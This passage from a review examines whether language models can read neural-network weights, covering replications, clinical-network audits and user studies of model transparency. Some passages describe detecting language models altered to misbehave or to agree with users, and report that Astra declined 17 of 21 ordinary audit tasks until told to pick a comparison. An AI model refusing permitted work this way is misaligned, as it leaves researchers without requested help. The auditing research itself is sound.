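The post describes eight experiments, and Astra had much more help in some than in others. Kundu (2026) summarizes them in *Same Fix, Different Weights* before repeating the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Task | What Astra could use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game each of four networks plays | weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape each of three image generators draws | weights as text | 3 of 3 |
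| Repair a network whose simulated car stalls at a ramp | weights as text | car succeeds in all 1,024 tests |
| Write networks for three games from nothing | the games' rules and source code | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Name the training language of three small language models | weights of the middle layers, Python | 6 of 6 |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python, up to 50 batches of test games | beats a trained network of equal size |
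| Tell which of two language models always agrees with the user | weights, Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with more access | also attention patterns on Astra's own prompts | right for all 3 pairs |
| Improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics | Python, the model's answers to practice problems | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Matthew Honnibal objected the next day that the post's claim about reading weights "natively" covered very different set-ups. Goworek and colleagues report that, by his count, only three experiments used raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model used Python. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) call this the most pointed critique. The difference matters because someone who has the weights and can run code can also run the network, and may learn more from its outputs than from its weights.

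Sean Goedecke argued that even the tool-free results took no special skill. Each game network receives several 10-by-10 grids, one for each kind of object, and the prompt named the kinds (the player, moving objects, rewards, obstacles). A few lines of code can calculate the overall size of the weights leaving each cell and plot it as a heatmap. For example, if a cell's weights into two hidden units are 0.3 and 0.4, their overall size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The paddle's row in Breakout stands out on such a map. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition described earlier, thought the post showed a model doing old-school interpretability research surprisingly well rather than anything "spooky".

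Astra had the most help in the experiment on Qwen. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, Qwen kept repeating its reasoning, and 93% of its answers on the mathematics test reached the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 0.016% of the model's weights, after which 33% of the answers reached it. The same approach did not significantly help another small model, which rarely repeated itself, so Astra fixed the repetition but did not improve Qwen's mathematical ability.

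A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was right, because a quite different repair may relieve the same symptom. Kundu reports that Claude, given the same model and up to 50 test runs, raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58% without changing the two layers that Astra had edited. It adjusted the output instead, making the choice of each next token more random and changing the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21%.

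### Where things are, but not how the game works

Goworek and colleagues began their replication the day after the post appeared and finished it in three days. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the four game networks three times each, and each model named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers kept the prompt the same but shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have been using the arrangement of the weights.

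Smaller models are less reliable. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried one of the post's examples and was pleased with the result. Goworek and colleagues found that, over 132 attempts, Qwen 3.8 27B named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

The team then trained networks on three games from outside the original study, so that Astra could not have seen the weights before. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player has to walk to a mole and hit it. Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game in every run. An earlier, less well-trained network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. The player hits a mole with the "do nothing" action, but Astra thought that the network avoids this action and that the player catches a mole by stepping on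 it.

In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship shoots at it. Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a moving target on the bottom row, but in all three runs it missed that the target fires the hazards and called the game Frogger. The third game is a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. In one run, Astra concluded that "up" and "down" probably fired shots, because they had strong weights although the player could not move up or down. It missed this in the other two runs.

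The labels on the input weights, which here name a cell and a kind of object, are enough to reconstruct a map. The effect of an action or the source of a hazard depends on weights deeper in the network or on rules outside it. Goworek and colleagues point out that the mechanics Astra missed are the ones an auditor would most need to know about.

They also asked Astra to identify which of two language models they had altered to misbehave, again by reading the weights as text without running code. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the alteration was part of the main training. When the alteration came afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10, a result that guessing would match or beat about one time in six. For small add-on sets of weights that gave a model a harmful or harmless persona, it was right in 23 of 32 cases, but on a harder set of add-ons it did no better than guessing. It never described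 what an altered model would do. An auditor would learn at most that one of two files looks suspicious, which could justify investigating it but wouldn't explain the model's behavior.

### Networks that a language model wrote

Language models can perfectly read some networks written by a language model. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a network that plays Breakout, then asked Claude and Astra separately to translate it into an ordinary Python program. Both models could do calculations on the weights but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Even when the models weren't told what the game was, they wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs.

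Only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two hidden units register the ball's direction, another four compute the column where it will come down, and the second layer steers the paddle to that column. The bricks have no effect on the network's output. The two translations matched each other and the notes Astra made when it wrote the network.

Very large weights help make such networks readable. In one of Kundu's tests, a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Claude's solution uses a hidden unit that computes tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity and never exceeds 0.07. At a velocity of 0.005 the unit outputs tanh(5) = 0.9999, and at −0.005 it outputs −0.9999. The unit's output therefore indicates almost nothing except which way the car is moving, and the network's rule is to push the car that way. In a game network trained in the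 usual way, nearly all the weights are in use and their typical size is 0.08, so the units do not switch cleanly between two values.

So far, networks have been readable in this way only for tasks that a short program can solve. Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write networks to recognize handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short list of rules. These networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same design gives 97%. Even for the games, the models' Python programs scored higher than the networks they wrote, so a user who wanted an explainable Breakout player would do better to ask for the program.

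A successful repair also does not show that a language model has understood the trained weights. Kundu asked Claude for ten repairs of networks that failed at simple control tasks. In nine of the repairs, Claude switched off the trained units and installed a textbook controller in their place. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a later preprint in which language models write the weights of a network that steers a real tractor, mentions a different outcome in an experiment by Lehmann, where Astra rebuilt trained game networks while Claude made small edits.

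### Which part of an answer comes from the weights

Ahmed tried to find out how much Claude Opus 5.5 reads from the weights and how much it supplies from memory. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and biases on five datasets, then gave Claude all the numbers as text, but no tools and no dataset or class names.

One of the datasets, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude named it with 90% confidence and had evidence from the weights. Seven hidden units had weights of one sign into outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in the usual class numbering, and weights of the opposite sign into the six animal outputs.

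Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7, which made no difference to the network's accuracy. Claude found the group at its new position but still assumed the usual numbering, and it interpreted nine pairs of classes, all of them wrongly. For example, it took automobile and truck to be deer and horse. It had read the grouping from the weights but recalled the names from the usual numbering. In a session with the original numbering, Claude had made this distinction itself: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

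With less famous datasets, the names Claude remembered were often wrong from the start. It mistook networks trained on Japanese characters for handwritten-digit classifiers. It also mistook all three fast-food photograph classifiers, and a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy, for CIFAR-10 networks. In the satellite network, Claude found a feature that responds to dark green and correctly worked out that it favours output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it stands for trees.

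Most of these results, including the one with renumbered outputs, come from single runs. Ahmed also points out that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader, so the errors do not show that Claude could never do it. In principle the weights contain the missing information, because a calculation from the pixels through all the layers could show which images raise a given output, however the outputs are numbered.

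Kundu found the same reliance on familiar answers in other kinds of network. To disguise four networks for simple control tasks, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs. This accidentally gave all four the shape of a well-known benchmark about landing a spacecraft on the moon, and Claude named that benchmark in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then chose a different shape, which turned out to match another benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other 7, Claude noticed that some inputs were unused and gave the right answer.

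Claude did better on questions about structure. It could use Python to examine the weights of three small language models, but it could not run the models. In all 15 attempts, it found the part of the model that copies earlier text, a part Kundu had located by running the models. It also recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when asked what language a model was trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters.

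Claude can reasonably use background knowledge, just as the researchers who studied curve detectors needed to know what a curve is. But a reader of Claude's answer cannot tell which parts came from the network. Claude writes "this output responds to dark green", which is a finding about the weights, in the same confident prose as "this output means frog", which is a guess. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. It was 80–85% for the wrong answers about Japanese characters, though in Kundu's test with Atari games it was much lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

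### Planted relationships in clinical networks

Liu and Yang, at Tianjin Medical University, ran the test closest to the hospital's problem. They simulated 20,000 patients with a bleed around the brain from a burst artery, and trained tanh networks to predict death within a month. Ten inputs were clinical, such as age and the severity of the bleed. The other ten were invented laboratory values from 0 to 10, called l1 to l10 here, which no medical textbook describes.

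In most of the simulated populations, Liu and Yang planted one relationship between the laboratory values and the risk of death. It was either a threshold or an interaction, and each added an amount to the logarithm of the odds:

threshold: 0.9 × max(l3 − 6, 0)

interaction: 1.6 × σ(l5) × σ(l8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

Values of l3 up to 6 add nothing, but a value of 8 adds 1.8, which multiplies the odds of death by about 6. The interaction is a smooth version of the two-drug example. The function σ is close to 0 for values well below 5 and close to 1 for values well above it. If l5 and l8 are both 8, the formula adds about 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about 5, but if one of them is 2 it adds almost nothing. Liu and Yang also trained "null" networks on populations with no planted relationship, and checked that each network had learned what they had planted.

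The language model had to explain the network and write a surrogate, a short formula that imitates it. The formula could contain terms for single inputs, terms that start at a threshold, and products of two inputs. A planted relationship counted as recovered if the surrogate gave it the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. This format is sensible because a clinician can read a statement like "risk rises once l3 passes 6", and anyone who can run the network can check it.

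Astra attempted this under three conditions. In the first, it had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In the other two, it had a calculator (a restricted form of Python) loaded with either the network's weights or only a function that returned the network's predictions. The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted relationship. The "no tools" figures are from runs with a one-sentence default instruction.

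| Weights and biases | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra did less well at 3,457 than its four out of six suggests. It recovered the interaction in only one of three runs, and made it 2.4 times too strong in that one. Repeated runs on the same network often gave different results. Astra's replies show why. It could not carry out the calculation it had planned, so it worked out the network's slopes for one average patient and applied them to everyone. The slopes were correct, but a formula made only of slopes is a straight-line formula and cannot contain an interaction, so this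 shortcut fails for the same reason that the exact formula for one patient does not explain the next patient.

The suicide-risk network has 751 weights and biases, so it is larger than the networks Astra read reliably and smaller than those where Astra began to make errors. The comparison is rough because the suicide-risk network has three times as many inputs as the networks Astra read.

### The same reading from rewritten weights

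A faithful reader should give the same account of two networks that compute the same function. Liu and Yang tested this on two networks with 105 weights and biases. They reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, the two rewrites that leave a tanh network's outputs unchanged. Astra found the same relationships as before, with strengths that changed from 2.35 to 2.44 and from 1.72 to 1.71. The surrogates accounted for 96–97% of the variation in the network's output.

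In small networks, Astra did not rely on the arbitrary order and signs of the units. Its reading failed in the shuffling test, which destroys the network's function. Together, these results are good evidence that a language model can work out a network's function from its weights and biases. They do not show that the hidden units have describable roles, because Astra described only how the inputs affect the output.

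### The calculator, and the weights it did not need

With the calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, including the largest networks. In 21 runs on null networks, it never reported a relationship at the places where Liu and Yang might have planted one. Repeated runs agreed closely, and each took about 13 minutes, compared with 23 to 62 minutes without tools. Three other GPT-6 models read the networks about as accurately.

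Seeing the weights made no measurable difference to the results. When the calculator returned only predictions, the surrogates fitted the networks as well as before, and the planted relationship was between 0.97 and 1.10 times as strong in the surrogate as in the network.

An audit of a biased network gave a similar result. Liu and Yang simulated a hospital whose records omit many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network trained on these records put the women's odds of death at about a fifth of the odds given by a network trained on complete records. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and got the age limit almost exactly right. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs and put the limit at 70.

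Whether Astra carried out the audit and repair tasks depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request. Under the default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 tasks. It argued, among other things, that nobody can say whether a group's risk is "lower than expected" without specifying a comparison. That is correct, and it applies to any explanation of this kind. An input's contribution likewise depends on where zero is on its scale. When Liu and Yang told Astra to choose a reasonable comparison, name it and continue, it declined none of the tasks.

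A simple script also found the biased group, in less than a second, and put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the script's search knowing what sort of group they were looking for, whereas Astra had to design its own search. Liu and Yang conclude that the language model's advantage is in planning the audit and reporting it in plain language.

Repairing the biased network was the only task that required the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. In one version, Astra had to raise the log-odds of the women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave everybody else's unchanged. No network of this kind can do that exactly, because its output cannot jump at the age of 65. Astra chose to minimize the largest error for any patient, so it raised everyone's log-odds by 0.8. That misses the target by 0.8 for every patient and is useless to a hospital. Astra did much better with a calculator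 and a stated tolerance, but a script that took 0.2 seconds still did slightly better.

### Faithful reports of noise

In the null networks, Astra with the calculator listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run that did not exist in the simulated patients. They were small accidental patterns left by training on a limited number of patients. The patterns were present in the networks, and Astra gave their sizes correctly. A typical one changed the log-odds of death by 0.3 to 0.5 over a laboratory value's whole range, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 to 1.6. Liu and Yang warn that someone who overlooked the sizes could mistake the patterns for medical findings.

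Retraining exposes some of these errors, but not all. When Olah, Turner and Conerly retrained their copying network, only the accidental connections changed. But when Liu and Yang trained three networks on different samples from the same simulated patients, all three learned the same false interaction between l3 and l10, which the planted threshold on l3 had somehow caused.

A faithful explanation of a patient's score should include such a pattern, just as it should include the accidental link between asthma and a broken wrist, but a doctor could mistake the pattern for a fact about the disease. A language model can help prevent this mistake only if it receives information besides the network, such as the size of the training sample or data from other patients.

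### Whether access to the weights adds anything

If Liu and Yang's preprint, *Computation, not weight access*, is right, an auditor could check a vendor's model through its predictions while the vendor keeps the weights secret. A study by Nusrat and Nusrat, which Liu and Yang describe, seems to contradict this. Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, read the weights of 18 small rule-based networks for planning radiotherapy and named the planted flaw in 16 of them. It did worse when it could only ask for a limited number of predictions.

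Liu and Yang think the two results fit together because the usefulness of the weights depends on how much computing and querying the auditor can do. In their view, the weights are the better source when the auditor has no calculator and few predictions to go on, but are unnecessary when it has a calculator and plenty of predictions. Across the studies, simple programs were often as good as the language model and faster, and it was harder to declare a healthy network healthy than to find a flaw.

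This is plausible for the networks they tested, but the test favoured black-box access. Liu and Yang scored each surrogate by how well it matched the network's outputs, and a method that uses only outputs can do well on that score. Predictions cannot distinguish networks that reach the same answers by different mechanisms, like the ones that add numbers on a clock. The planted relationships were also smooth and affected many patients. Thousands of queries could miss behaviour that occurs only for one rare combination of inputs. The weights can sometimes be used to rule out such behaviour for a whole range of inputs, as the bounds for the thermometer alarm showed, but earlier results mean no efficient method can do this for every network. Liu and Yang did not ask Astra for such guarantees.

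The results of tests with language models are less clear. The MIT team's Astra could not tell from the weights which of two models always agreed with the user, while Kundu's Claude could in all 6 runs, which covered three pairs of models. Kundu had given Claude a table linking the models' internal signals to words, which it used to see which model copied answers more strongly. An auditor with black-box access could have told the models apart without the weights by asking a few questions that included wrong suggestions. The agreeable models went along with the user's suggestion every time, while the honest ones accepted wrong suggestions only 16–23% of the time. Reading the weights would be more useful if the auditor did not know what to ask.

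There is also some evidence that reading raw weights helps little with editing them. Liu and Yang cite experiments by Singh in which reading the weights hardly helped a language model predict what an edit would do.

*Weight Oracles* (2026), by Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, instead trains a language model specifically to read weights. According to Liu and Yang, this model has 3 billion parameters and diagnoses properties of small transformers from their raw weights. Ahmed reports that it simulated such networks on new examples with up to 99% accuracy. It too leaves part of the work to ordinary code. Liu and Yang's networks were about ten times larger than the ones it reads but simpler in design, so the two results don't show which approach would work better on the same network.

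All of this evidence is recent and thin. It comes from preprints, working notes and blog posts, most of which appeared within weeks of the MIT post, and many results are based on one to five runs. Goworek and colleagues used the models they were testing to write most of their code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. Liu and Yang used simulated patients, networks with at most 38,401 weights and biases, and mainly one family of language models. Language models in everyday use are many thousands of times larger than those networks, so the calculator results on small clinical networks are little evidence about them.

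## What people understand when shown a model's numbers

The fifth premise is that even a correct reading of a network's weights has to be useful to the person who receives it. Researchers can test this by showing people a model's numbers and measuring how well they then use the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 people in total. The experiments used linear models, which are far easier to read than a network.

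### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The simpler of the two models was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these numbers and added coefficients for six more inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each, and the two models' rounded predictions matched for all but one apartment. Any consistent difference in how people used the model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

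The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups were given a model, which used either two or eight inputs and had its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real prices afterwards, and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

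People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's prediction best. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which is easy to estimate in one's head. Some people seem to have learned the formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants who had seen it on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than other participants did, even before they saw the model's prediction for the new apartment.

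But being able to predict the model's output did not lead to better decisions. These participants followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. On average, participants made the model's predictions worse by adjusting them, so following the model more closely would have helped.

The last two apartments tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at about $1.5 million, but would have priced it at about $0.8 million with one bathroom. Two extra bathrooms can hardly add $700,000 to a one-bedroom apartment. All the groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who did not.

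Results for the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were less consistent. Seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction, but it made their price estimates less accurate. The group without a model was more accurate than any group with one.

The table compares the four experiments. "Following" refers to ordinary apartments and compares the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one.

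| People | Main change in the set-up | Following the model | Correcting its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | none | no difference | worse with coefficients visible |
| 750 | all prices divided by ten | no difference | worse with coefficients visible |
| 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no difference | no difference |
| 800 | a warning about unusual apartments for half the people | not compared | worse with coefficients visible, but only without the warning |

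In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the others, although both experiments gave the same result. The negative weight on the total number of rooms may have confused people. It accounted for the correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, but a participant could easily have taken it for an error.

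### Why the coefficients hid the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations: information overload, in which people occupied with a formula fail to notice that an apartment is unusual, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula had guessed the prediction well, so for the unusual apartments the guess they saw was far too high.

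In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. This let the researchers measure how much people changed their minds, which is called the weight of advice. If someone first guesses $800,000, then sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000, the weight of advice is 100,000 / 200,000 = 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes as well as other participants did, perhaps because they had already considered each apartment without the model.

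In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could not anchor them. Half of them also saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the absurd predictions than people who did not, but the difference was no longer significant when the message was shown. This favours overload as the explanation, though the effect may not have disappeared. For the more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a gap as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about one time in ten.

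The researchers suggest that a decision aid should warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, and hide the coefficients until users want them. The warning would also help the doctor whose patient takes a drug that nobody in the training data took.

### From a linear model to a network

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that such results do not generalize to complex models, because anyone can predict a linear model's output with simple multiplication. They are right about the favourable result, since nobody could learn to guess the output of the suicide-risk network, with its 751 weights and biases, the way participants learned the two-input formula.

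The unfavourable results carry over more easily. For a single prediction, a ReLU network reduces to an exact linear formula, so users can be shown the same kind of display that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested. A network with 62 inputs would have 62 coefficients instead of eight. Practice would also help less, because the network may use a different formula for the next patient. The harm may not be the same, however. People may have stared at the apartment coefficients because they could use them, and they might ignore a page of 751 numbers.

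Alqaraawi and colleagues ran an online study with 64 people, using a real network that recognizes objects in photographs. Half of the participants saw saliency maps, which colour the pixels that counted for or against a result. A program makes each map by passing the network's output back through the layers until each pixel has a share. Like the scores and contributions described earlier, the map is the result of a calculation on the network, not a display of its weights.

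Each person judged 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would recognize a cat or a horse in the new one. People who also saw maps of which pixels mattered in the similar photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without maps and 50% for random guessing. The maps helped people notice some of the features that the network responds to, but were little help in predicting its result on a new photograph. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond explanations of single cases.

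### Seeing the calculation or trying other inputs

Users can also learn about a model by changing its inputs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, compared this with showing users the calculation. Their linear model sorted applicants for a master's degree into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores and grades. The 199 participants, most of whom knew little about algorithms, answered 12 questions about how the model behaves.

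One group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups each used a different interface. Some interfaces showed the calculation as a bar chart of weighted attributes adding up to the decision, and the others hid it. In two of the interfaces, people could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. In the other two, they could only browse fixed examples.

| What people could use | Right answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Own rating of understanding (1–7) |
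|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Fixed examples, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fixed examples, calculation shown | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable inputs, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable inputs, calculation shown | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces improved understanding, but the gain from fixed examples with a hidden calculation was not statistically significant. On average, adjustable inputs added about two right answers, and a visible calculation added about one. People with adjustable inputs also spent almost five minutes longer, and some of their gain may come from the extra time.

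Anyone would guess that better grades help an applicant, so a right answer about grades does not prove that a person has learned anything about the model. The researchers handled this problem well by hiding the names of three attributes and asking what would happen if, say, "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. The same problem affects language models that read weights. Ahmed renumbered a classifier's outputs for the same reason, to separate what a reader learns from the model from what the reader already believes.

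People were poor judges of how well they understood the model. Showing them the calculation raised their scores but not their ratings of their own understanding. Those with more technical experience rated themselves higher but did not score higher. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants said they did not want a machine to make such decisions however it worked, which is a reasonable position and does not mean they failed to understand the model.

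Even with adjustable inputs and a visible calculation, people missed more than a third of the questions about a linear model. Still, adjustable inputs look more promising for networks than a bar chart, because they work with any model and don't require the weights. But they can seriously mislead someone who changes only one input at a time. A patient who takes neither drug in the two-drug network could try adding each drug separately, see no change, and conclude that both are harmless. The interface would have to suggest trying both at once, and a computer can find such combinations more reliably than a patient can.

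### A display of weights that looked wrong

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested a display that comes close to showing people a model's weights. Their "E-meter", a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words, rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only the overall rating. The other also coloured each word according to its weight, from green for positive to red for negative.

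Before trying the E-meter, 74 participants watched both versions run on Latin filler text and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After using both to write about an emotional experience, half the participants preferred each version, and they trusted the two equally. Thirteen said the colours distracted them, although their answers to a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental effort between the versions.

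Some people preferred the plain version because they thought it took the context of their writing into account. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it believed this, but both versions used the same word weights and ignored context. The colours also let people see errors that they could not see in the plain version. One participant was bothered that the meter had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

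In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students while they used the system. Several were puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative. People use "I" more often when they are in a low mood, so the weight was justified, but it made the system look wrong. The colours accurately showed the model's weights, but other students misread them, assuming that the rating was the ratio of green words to red ones. If "angry" has a weight of −3 and three pleasant words have weights of 0.5 each, the total is −1.5, so the rating is negative even though most of the coloured words are green.

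Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, in which users start with a simple display and can ask for more detail. The E-meter would first show only its rating. Pressing a button would bring up a sentence about how the rating uses positive and negative words, and pressing it again would show the few words that mattered most. Further presses could show the remaining words and where the data came from. For a medical risk score, the last stage could be a tool that lets users change a patient's details and see how the risk changes.

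They did not test this design. It would avoid overload, but many users would probably never press the button and would see only the plain display, which led people to overestimate the system. So the first sentence would have to correct the likely mistake, for example by saying that the rating adds up single words and ignores their context.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Training in statistics does not prevent these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 machine learning practitioners a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Some used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. The others had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so users can look at each curve separately.

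The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model learned that being exactly 38 makes a high income much more likely, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three of the 11 noticed that education appeared twice under different names, which splits its importance between two inputs. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

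In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident in the model than the rest, but no less confident in the explanation. Few people in any group voiced suspicions, and only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness to use. People shown the additive model's charts read them more accurately than people shown SHAP charts.

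Neither of these models is a neural network, and none of these experiments showed anyone a network's weights. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who study weights professionally, and even they have only partly described the network with 432 parameters. A patient or a loan applicant could hardly do better with the raw numbers of a larger network.

### What published weights are good for

Publishing a model's numbers can be worthwhile even if they explain nothing to most users. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, recommends reporting enough detail for others to apply a model and test it. A hospital in another country can run a network on its own patients and find that the risk scores are too high there, even if no one at the hospital understands the weights. To run the network, though, the hospital needs the architecture, activation functions and input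 coding as well as the weights and biases.

Some developers of language models publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called open weights. Outsiders can then run a model as often as they like, look inside it, change it and repeat each other's experiments. Access to the weights of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B allowed researchers to split them into pieces. However, if a bank uses such a model to turn down a loan, the applicant does not learn the reason from the weights. The applicant also cannot tell whether the bank uses the published version, what instructions it added, or which personal data it gave the model.

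Disclosure also has drawbacks. Mei and colleagues point out that attackers can use information about how a system works, and that too much information may lower users' trust. They also discuss model cards, short documents in which developers state what a model is for and where its limits are. They consider these concise formats important for telling people what a system can do, but warn that a disclosure may still contain nothing useful. A developer could warn in a model card that the apartment model overvalues bathrooms, but only if somebody had already found the problem. That warning would help a buyer more than the coefficient of $350,000.

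### What a refused customer can use

European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2023, Mei and colleagues complained that the phrase was so vague that lawyers and developers had to guess its meaning. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the phrase on 27 February 2025, when it ruled in the credit-scoring case described earlier (C-203/22) that a complex formula does not count as an explanation.

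The apartment experiments support the Court's view of what people can use. The eight-coefficient formula was short by credit-scoring standards, but the people who saw it did worst. A customer who wants to challenge a decision has to find out whether the company used wrong data or used correct data unreasonably. A formula helps her do that only if she can work through it and knows what a reasonable result would be.

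The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the explanation could be, "With one bathroom instead of three, the predicted price would fall from about $1.5 million to about $0.8 million." This contains no coefficients, but it makes the model's mistake much easier to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test such statements. The closest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants answered about seven of 12 questions correctly when they could change the inputs but could not see the calculation.

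A single statement about what would have improved her score tells a customer less than an interface she can explore, because the company chooses which change to mention. It could truthfully say that a higher income would have improved her score and leave out that a different address would have too. For a network, the statement also applies only to the change it describes. If a higher income would have helped only together with a longer credit history, a customer told only about income may wait a year and see no improvement. So the company should name the data that mattered most and say which changes work only in combination.

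### Checking the explanation against the model

The best argument for giving someone the numbers is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiment. They read the model's coefficients to find apartments on which it fails. They could see at once that adding $350,000 for each bathroom would produce absurd prices for an apartment with many bathrooms and few other rooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same coefficient distracted participants from the mistake, but it led the researchers to it because they were looking for failures and had time to think about unusual cases.

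An expert can therefore use the numbers on behalf of people who cannot, which matters because people cannot check a summary just by reading it. In the credit-scoring case, the company gave an explanation that contradicted the result it had used. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with experience in machine learning were just as confident in the explanation when the names on the charts were wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

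Many of these checks need only the model's predictions, as the experiments on simulated clinical networks showed. But the auditor has to know that the model being tested is the one that made the decision. An auditor who holds the weights can run the customer's data through a model that the company cannot change between tests, and compare the result with the decision on record.

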